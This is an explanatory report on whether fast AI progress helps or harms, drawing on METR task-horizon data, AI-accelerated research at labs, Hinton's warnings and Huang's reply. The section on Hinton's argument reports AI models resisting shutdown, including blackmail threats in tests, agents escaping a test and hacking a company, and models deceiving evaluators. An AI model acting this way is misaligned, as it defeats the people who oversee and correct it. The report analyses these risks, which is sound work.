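# Rapid AI progress: does its speed make outcomes better or worse?

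## What "pace" means and how fast AI is improving

The pace of AI progress is how quickly the most advanced AI systems improve. People disagree about whether a fast pace makes the outcome better or worse. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, expects fast progress and has urged people to worry about it. Others hope it will bring cures, economic growth and safer AI sooner.

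Frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, set the pace of progress. Some researchers expect them to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People on Hinton's side most fear a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which could go as far as human extinction. Companies that build frontier models do capability research, which makes systems more capable, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Both need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI.

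### Speeds that people confuse

AI's abilities, its adoption and the economy change at different speeds. According to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), OpenAI was finding in late 2025 that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already handled everyday questions. That year's largest gains were in coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, and most people never use them.

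Revenue is a fair measure of uptake because it shows what customers pay for. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold partway through 2026. Economy-wide changes in output, wages and which jobs exist tend to come later still, because firms have to reorganise their work before a better tool raises what they produce. In this report, "pace" refers only to how fast AI's abilities improve.

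Developers could also take longer in several ways. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement at the frontier without stopping it. A pause is a temporary stop to improving frontier models. Starting later means postponing an advance and then making it at the old speed. Suppose a much more capable system would arrive in twelve months. Any of these could delay it to twenty-four. At half speed, the world spends twice as long with every intermediate system. With a year's pause at the halfway point, it spends the whole extra year with the halfway system. If developers start a year late, the extra year passes before any of the new systems exist. The choice matters because some dangers build up for as long as a given system is in the world, and others come with each advance.

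Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for pacing in an essay of 12 September 2026. He wanted the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### The length of task an AI can finish

The best-known measure of pace comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "50% time horizon," the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

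METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

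A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. Nor does the AI have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

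Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the growth in the length of tasks AI models can do. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Task length doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

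Estimates based on many models agree with that rough arithmetic. The 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The essay *METR Time Horizons* concluded from this that the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 was about three and a half months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old trend.

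The method is also close to the limit of what it can measure. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few harder ones to set an upper bound. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure as well as improving fast. The doubling time of three and a half months is for models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has an equally firm estimate for the strongest models of late 2026.

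Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived, because a computer scores them and they involve no colleagues and few penalties for mistakes, and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of the complaint about realism. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers found that human maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass the automatic tests in a popular coding benchmark. If the flaw were constant over time, correcting for it would lower the trend line without changing its slope. METR did find similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, starting from different levels.

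In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also challenges the slope of METR's chart. Naam finds much shorter horizons than the benchmark suggests, using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That growth data covers only a few months, but it comes from real work, which METR's task set only imitates.

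### What a shorter doubling time does to the time left

Suppose some preparation, a law or a safety technique, has to be ready when AI can finish tasks of a certain length. The time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go, which is the base-2 logarithm of the target length divided by the present length. Starting from 12 hours:

| Target task, in human working time | Doublings to go | Months left if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Months left if it doubles every 3.5 months |
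|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 12 | 6 |
| One month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 27 | 13 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 52 | 26 |

If the old trend continues from February 2026, AI should be able to do year-long tasks around the middle of 2030. If the newer, faster trend continues, it should be able to do them in the spring of 2028. The starting point is very uncertain, but this affects the forecast less than the choice of trend does. At the faster rate, year-long tasks would be 30 months away if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5 hours, and 17 months away if it had a horizon of 66 hours. That 13-month difference is half the difference between the dates the two trends give.

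### The speed-up at Anthropic

Companies test and use new models before releasing them, so public models show only part of the frontier. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

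The figure rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's overall judgement was a wider range, 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies.

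Such an index has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, and a point near the top may not represent the same gain in ability as a point near the bottom. METR added that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate the models' abilities, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, ran a similar check across four measures. Progress on three sped up at about the time that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. Progress on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, continued at a steady rate.

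Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

### How well models predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving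 the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 to 47%.

Pachocki writes that the model with a loss of 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, one after another, although the change in loss seems small. Nobody had known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's record also shows the loss falling much more steeply in 2026 than in earlier years.

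That steepening overstates the change in pace, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The gains came from later stages of training and from reasoning, which the loss does not measure, so the baseline looks slow partly because it leaves them out. Companies also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their losses are not directly comparable. Loss also has a floor, set by how much of the text is unpredictable in principle, and no one knows where it is. Near that floor, the curve will flatten even if ability keeps rising.

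### Progress that feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI. A company trains a model that writes code, runs experiments and suggests changes to the training method, so the next model arrives sooner. That model is a better researcher and shortens the following round further. People can direct every step of this process, as they do now, or, in the extreme case, none of them.

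Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether research speeds up enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems, since the easy improvements are made first. If it does, the effect is large. Suppose the horizon again starts at 12 hours and the first doubling takes 3.5 months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Year-long tasks then arrive after 19 months, instead of 26 at a constant pace. On paper, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 35 months, though some resource would run short long before then.

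Compute is one possible bottleneck, because an AI that designs a hundred experiments in an hour still has to wait for chips to run them. Work that AI does not yet speed up is another. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.85 times as fast, and even instant coding would at most double its speed. METR's Kwa used this limit to interpret Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. That rise could not happen under a strict bottleneck, so Kwa infers that AI more than doubles the productivity of individual researchers. Others at METR disagree, and much of the extra code may be less valuable than earlier code.

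The evidence that the loop has begun is strongest at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and one person's speed is not the company's.

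At OpenAI, by contrast, Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Direct tests gave modest results. In July 2026 METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers in a public contest had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while each 1% gain would cost an estimated $2,500 in human labour. Stronger models have come out since. A month after the test, in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*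 (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush found that public discoveries of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematical results somewhat. New optimisation methods, the category closest to AI research, showed no dramatic change, though companies may be keeping such methods to themselves.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. It said that it had little confidence in this finding and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

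### How earlier forecasts fared

Progress turned out to be faster than the seven-month trend predicted. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025, which would have grown to about five hours by February 2026 on that trend. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, although its confidence interval extends down to five.

According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, many experts pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025, then brought them forward again within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

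Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's range for Anthropic starts at 1.3 times. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid takeoff, while Naam's data on real tasks put OpenAI well behind it. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz's comparison uses the speed of research and Naam's uses the length of ordinary jobs.

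In March 2025, Anthropic made the boldest forecast, telling the US government to expect AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 (recounted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). That forecast now looks close to right in mathematics, but METR concluded in November 2026 that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

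## Hinton's warning, the optimists' reply and the opinion surveys

Hinton expects AI to become much more intelligent than people, and he fears this will happen before anyone knows how to control it. His best-known opponent, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, thinks speed brings prosperity and engineers can deal with the dangers. They disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Whether building it more slowly would make it safer is a separate question, and surveys of researchers suggest that many people answer the two questions differently.

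### How Hinton's view changed

Hinton worked for about 50 years on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units, because he wanted to understand how the brain learns. He used to think that human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025). Rapid progress in language models over the year before May 2023 changed his mind. That month he left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, and he told the Guardian that large models might be much better than the brain. He feared that AI could end civilisation within 20 years, according to Der Freitag's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a German version of the interview. He had no remedy to offer, though he wished he could say something as simple as "stop burning carbon".

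By August 2025, Hinton thought five to 20 years was a reasonable bet for the arrival of human-level AI. That December, he told CNN that he was probably more worried than when he left Google. He said AI had "progressed even faster than I thought", particularly at reasoning and deceiving people (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). He illustrated this speed with METR's older estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, which METR's newer data superseded the following month.

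In September 2026, two days after Amodei called for pacing, Hinton told Australian radio that the call was sensible (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). He said that most experts now expect AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, that nobody knows whether people can keep such systems under control, and that it would be foolish to build them before solving that problem. The same month, according to Mint, he told members of the US Congress that people had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to get control of AI.

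Hinton meant that year as the time left to write rules, improve safety tests and learn to contain models securely, not as a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. He was speaking in a podcast interview on 6 October, which Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026) describes at length in Chinese. His reason was that recursive self-improvement could suddenly shorten a period that looks comfortable now. A week before, he had co-signed a paper on that possibility with Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. They called the evidence preliminary and listed compute, data and training time as possible bottlenecks.

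His estimate of the time left varies. It was about a year in September, one or two years in early October, and perhaps a few years in a Guardian interview at about the same time, according to UDN's *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」*. The Guardian figure, however, referred to the time people have to get used to sharing the world with another kind of intelligence. The estimates convey urgency but are too imprecise to plan around.

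In the October podcast, Hinton also said that developers of frontier models should have to show a regulator that a model is safe before selling it, as drug companies must with new medicines, and that independent experts should check the evidence. He did not want AI development to stop. He said it is too useful in science and medicine, too much money depends on it, and some companies and countries would continue anyway. He compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. He gave Amodei's pacing plan an A and Amodei's courage in publishing it an A+.

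Hinton can consistently oppose building superintelligence for now while wanting work on useful AI to continue. But requiring approval before release would not be enough to prevent superintelligence while allowing useful AI, because a company can build and run a model without releasing it. Hinton has said that a model stored as a file does nothing, and that the danger starts when its developers run it to test it.

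### The steps of his argument

Hinton first claims that digital systems can learn more than people can. Many copies of one model can study different data at the same time, then pool what they have learned by merging the changes in their connections. People can pass on knowledge only through words and examples, which is much slower. In the October interview Hinton also described distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one by copying the probabilities it gives to every possible answer, as well as its final choice. An ability that was expensive to develop can then spread to cheap systems.

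He also expects capable systems to seek control. An AI is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if nobody switches it off. Hinton says an AI that believes someone is trying to stop it will deceive people to survive and finish its task. He cites tests in which models threatened blackmail when facing shutdown, and the agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

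Training may make such behaviour hard to spot. Developers reward a model for answers that evaluators like, and Hinton worries that a clever enough model learns to pass the evaluation without acquiring the values behind it. If so, a good test result doesn't show whether the model has those values. The Bengali-language outlet Ajker Patrika notes that some critics say the agents in these incidents were only following instructions, and that people are reading human motives into software. But a system that pursues a goal in a way nobody intended is dangerous whether or not it has motives. A better objection is that most of the evidence comes from staged tests, which may be a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere.

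Hinton then argues that people would struggle to control something much more intelligent than themselves. In 2023 he said he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. He asked people to imagine an AI as far above us as we are above frogs. He said keeping it off the internet would not help, because it could persuade people to do things as long as it could talk to them. The lack of examples is thin evidence, though, because frogs did not design us the way we design AI. Hinton has come to put his hopes in that difference. He told NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that developers should spend a lot of money finding out whether they can make AIs that "always like us more than they like themselves."

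Hinton also thinks profit drives AI companies to build ever more capable models, and that they claim to want regulation but oppose almost any particular rule. In November 2026 he said that Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk understand the risks but prefer the money, according to 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). Altman and Musk had by then joined Amodei in calling for slower work at the frontier, but Hinton was suspicious of the call.

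Hinton says companies spend too little on safety. In 2025 he suggested that they give it about a third of their computing power, far more than they gave it at the time. CBS News asked the companies he had criticised what share they gave, and none provided a number (*"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*).

Only the claims about companies and safety work imply that speed is a problem. If AI will outthink people, seek control and prove impossible to restrain, it will be dangerous whenever it arrives. Slowing down helps if developers can use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. It helps much less if they can learn that only by studying more capable systems, since slowing down delays those too. So someone could accept Hinton's whole account of the danger and still doubt that slowing down would reduce it.

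### What he means by 10 to 20 percent

Hinton puts the chance that AI will take control from people at 10% to 20%, which is also Musk's estimate. He called the figure a "wild guess", according to Fortune, and has repeated that description since. In the interview with CBS News, he said the chance is very likely above 1% and very likely below 99%, and he thought nearly all experts would accept that.

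News reports often change what Hinton's number refers to. In 2025 he was talking about AI taking over. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) applies the number to societal collapse, and UDN applies it to human extinction in the coming decades. A takeover could lead to extinction, but it could also leave people alive and powerless, and society could collapse without one.

In the autumn of 2026, Hinton explained to the Guardian why he puts a number on the risk. He said you would not get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that he gives a figure to show that the risk is serious. He added that AI differs from other dangers because people would not get a second chance, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

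The comparison makes a good case for taking the risk seriously, but it supports a stronger conclusion than the one Hinton draws. Refusing to board the bus corresponds to stopping AI development, while Hinton expects it to continue and wants it steered. His estimate of 10% to 20% is also consistent with slowing down helping a lot or hardly at all. If the risk is 15% at today's pace, halving the pace might lower it to 10%, or only to 14.9%.

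He also thinks AI will do a great deal of good. He expects radically new drugs and much better cancer treatment, partly because AI can compare the huge amounts of data that medical scanners produce. He hopes for progress in education and on climate change. He uses AI in his own research. When he returned to a learning algorithm he had studied 30 years earlier, a GPT model found a problem with his new idea, proposed an experiment, ran it and gave him the result within minutes, which would once have taken a graduate student about a week.

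In December 2025 Hinton said he was not sure whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In November 2026 he told the Guardian that humanity might have been "better off never developing" AI, according to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*. In the same interview he rejected the label "doomer" and said a wonderful future was still possible.

### His record as a forecaster

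In 2016, Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than people and radiology would no longer be a profession. He advised against training any more radiologists. AI has since spread through almost every part of radiology, but there is still a shortage of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*.

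In June 2026 Hinton gave two reasons for the error, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes at length. The first was that much of the cost of a scan is the radiologist's time, so hospitals did more scans when AI made reading them cheaper. The second was that he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student, who did not much like people and had found a post in which he only interpreted scans, but most radiologists do much more than that.

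*Fool's Expertise* (2026), a post on the blog The Observation Deck, argues more broadly that Hinton knows what AI can learn but makes claims about matters far outside his field. His record partly supports this. He kept working on neural networks through two periods when funding and interest dried up. In 2009 a reviewer rejected a paper by his colleague Yoshua Bengio, saying neural networks had no place at a machine-learning conference. Three years later Hinton and his students built an image-recognition program that beat its rivals, and Google bought their company for $44 million. He was right about what the method could do, and if anything he underestimated how fast it would improve. His forecasts were poor when they also depended on how hospitals and their customers would behave.

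| When | What Hinton forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Radiology would cease to be a profession within five years | Wrong, although AI now reads many scans |
| Before 2023 | Human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away | He abandoned the estimate |
| August 2025 | Human-level AI would come in five to 20 years | Open |
| December 2025 | In 2026 AI would improve further and become able to replace many more jobs | Right about the improvement; people dispute the effect on jobs |
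| September 2026 | People had about a year to get control of AI | Too vague to score |
| November 2026 | An AI "Chernobyl" could come in 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |

The November forecast is the easiest to test. Hinton uses "a Chernobyl" to mean a worldwide power cut caused by an AI attack, or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. He thinks people would recover from it and that it would make world leaders take the danger seriously. But he said only that such an event could happen, so if none happens in 2027, that would weaken his view without refuting it.

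Hinton's forecasts about jobs deserve the most caution, because they repeat the reasoning that failed for radiology. In December 2025 he said that AI could already replace call-centre workers. Six months later, in the podcast episode *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), the host told him that where AI takes the simple calls, staff now spend longer on the remaining ones and do more for each customer.

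Hinton's expertise covers only part of the risk of losing control. He has a good record on questions about what future AI systems will be able to do. But whether an AI that could take control would do so also depends on what companies, governments and other AI systems do to prevent it, and he has no special knowledge of that. His radiology error is a reason to distrust quick steps from "AI can do this" to "this will happen". It is a weaker reason to feel comfortable with a fast pace, because hospitals had ten years to work out what to do with AI.

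### Huang's attack and Hinton's answers

In an interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, published on 23 September 2026, Huang said he loved Hinton and hated his predictions. He said the estimate of catastrophe was "not grounded on science", and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He called such forecasts hurtful because they might scare young people out of going to college, and said the people who make them have a horrible track record. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he also called Hinton irresponsible and brought up the radiologists.

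Hinton had already admitted that his number was a guess. He answered Huang in a CNN interview, saying that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, so Huang's confidence has no better basis than Hinton's own, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang also makes forecasts, and that same month he told CBS News that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was 0%, as Standart's *Шефът на Nvidia с прогноза за 2030* reports in Bulgarian. He had earlier avoided a direct answer when the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him about Musk's estimate of 20%, according to Kundu in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he doesn't know*. Hinton's and Huang's figures do not strictly conflict, because only Huang's is limited to the years before 2030.

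There is also little evidence for Huang's claim that the warnings do harm. In January 2026 he complained that talk of doom scares people away from investing in AI that would be safer and more useful, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'*. But he told Klein that venture capitalists put $500 billion into AI companies in the six months before September. The warnings may have done harm in other ways, but they have not driven away investors on any visible scale.

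Each side also questions the other's motives. Hinton says Huang has "a large financial interest" in fast progress because he wants to sell more chips. Huang suspects that people who warn of catastrophe want attention or political advantage. The investor Michael Burry thinks AI leaders may be hiding a slowdown in progress, or making their products sound powerful to raise the value of their companies before selling shares. Any of these suspicions could be correct, but a speaker's motives don't show whether the claims are true.

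Huang's most substantial argument is that safety is ordinary engineering. He says AI is software with an objective and no will of its own, and that engineers have to isolate it while they test it and teach it which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. 董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* that Huang regards safety and evaluation as part of progress in AI and does not consider an unsafe technology advanced. Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its chips and 20% into designing them, whereas most AI companies put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects that balance to reverse at the AI companies.

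Huang expects more than Hinton asks for. A company that spent 80% of its effort on checking its models would go well beyond the third of computing power that Hinton wanted for safety research, although the two are different kinds of work. Huang also said that if companies cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down." He trusts companies to make the change unprompted and to hold back products they cannot control, and points out that they face civil and possibly criminal liability if they do not. Hinton wants someone outside the companies to check. Liability works best for harm that people can repair or compensate, but Hinton is most afraid of harm that nobody could undo.

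### What optimists expect from speed

Huang is the clearest advocate of speed. He wants the United States to develop AI as fast as it can for the sake of prosperity, whatever China does. He expects new companies and industries, because people with more powerful tools find more they want to do. He says AI has created more than half a million jobs in recent years, and that radiologists are in greater demand because AI lets hospitals treat more patients. Musk expects AI to take everyone's job and to pay for a "universal high income", according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026). Despite his optimism, Musk now says that frontier development should slow, as does Altman, whose company helped start the race.

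### What AI researchers prefer

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That October, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Among other things, they asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic for humanity's future.

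About 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%). Four in five chose the current speed or a somewhat slower or faster one.

Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removed the most common practical objection to slowing down, that more reckless competitors would catch up. Someone who chose "somewhat slower" might therefore still oppose a slowdown by a single company or country. If "all projects" includes safety research, a slower world would have more time but no more safety research for each advance in capability. The question was a good way to find out whether researchers like speed in itself, but it could not show which policies they would support.

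The answers also date from October 2023, so "current speed" meant the speed at that time, about half the pace METR measured for models released in 2024 and 2025. The 62% of researchers who chose that speed or a slower one would now want AI to slow down if they still preferred the same pace. But some of them may have expected the acceleration or come to welcome it, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would answer today.

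Asked about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, 58% of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% gave at least 10%. The median was 5%, so Hinton's estimate is higher than the typical researcher's, though many share it. Only 35% wanted slower progress, so many of those who gave these outcomes at least a 5% chance did not want to slow down. They may have thought that the benefits were worth the risk, or that a slower pace would not reduce it.

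Most respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said public concern about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Even so, 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. They agreed much more on this than on speed, perhaps because more safety research need not slow AI development.

Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, and their survey results support this. When they asked researchers for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, the typical answer was 17 years away. When they gave other researchers a set of years and asked for the chance of reaching the same point by each one, the answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast also moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

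Estimates of extinction risk also vary with the kind of expert. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range predictions, gave 0.38%. Averaging such answers shows what informed people believe, but it cannot supply evidence about a technology that does not yet exist.

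### What the public and AI employees say

American adults are much more worried about the speed of AI progress than researchers were in 2023. In a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI in the United States is developing too quickly, 25% said the pace is about right, and 8% said it is too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

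About eight in ten thought that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be high priorities for the government. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans also gave a high priority to promoting innovation, so the poll did not find that the public wants AI to stop. It also did not find much trust in those who would have to slow AI down, as 39% said that neither party could do a good job of handling it.

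The poll is strong evidence that a slowdown would have political support, at least until people saw its downsides. It is weak evidence about the pace of frontier models, because most people never see them. Someone who says that AI is developing too fast may be thinking of a chatbot at work or a relative's lost job. Those effects depend on how quickly firms adopt AI, and they could keep spreading for years even if frontier models stopped improving tomorrow. The poll also doesn't show whether the public and the experts disagree, because the researchers answered a different question three years earlier.

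Employees of the AI companies do see the frontier, and by September 2026 more than 1,300 of them had signed a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Among other things, they asked for outside safety auditors. Because the signers chose to take part, we can't infer from the letter what most employees think. The letter is useful because its signers know what happens inside their companies when a safety concern threatens to delay a model, though they are no better placed than other researchers to judge whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

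Huang supported the request for auditors but rejected the reason for it, telling Klein that nobody is pushing the companies to ship untested products. According to Dina, he also said he had not heard before of company heads wanting exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules in order to slow down. The survey of AI researchers does not help settle this disagreement, because Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine everyone slowing down together.

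## What waiting costs: lives and benefits postponed

If advanced AI is going to cure diseases and raise incomes, some people will die or stay poor because it came a year later than it could have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Hinton, Huang and Amodei all expect AI to do a lot for medicine, so none of them would dispute that delay does harm. It is harder to estimate how large that harm would be and how much of it a slowdown at the frontier would cause.

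The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. That is the most lives that could be lost by delaying AI for a year. Such a delay would push back every later cure by a year, so the number of lives lost would be roughly the number of deaths those cures would eventually prevent each year. That would be about 31 million if the cures prevented half of all deaths, and about 3 million if they prevented 5%.

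### Amodei's forecast for medicine

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The five to ten years start when such a system exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026.

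Amodei reasons that a few discoveries, about one a year, produce more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include the gene-editing tool CRISPR, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come years after they could have been made. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that someone clever enough to make the connections could find many more such discoveries, and that AI could find them at least ten times as fast. Hindsight may make this argument look stronger than it is, because people remember the overlooked ideas that worked and forget the equally promising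 ones that failed.

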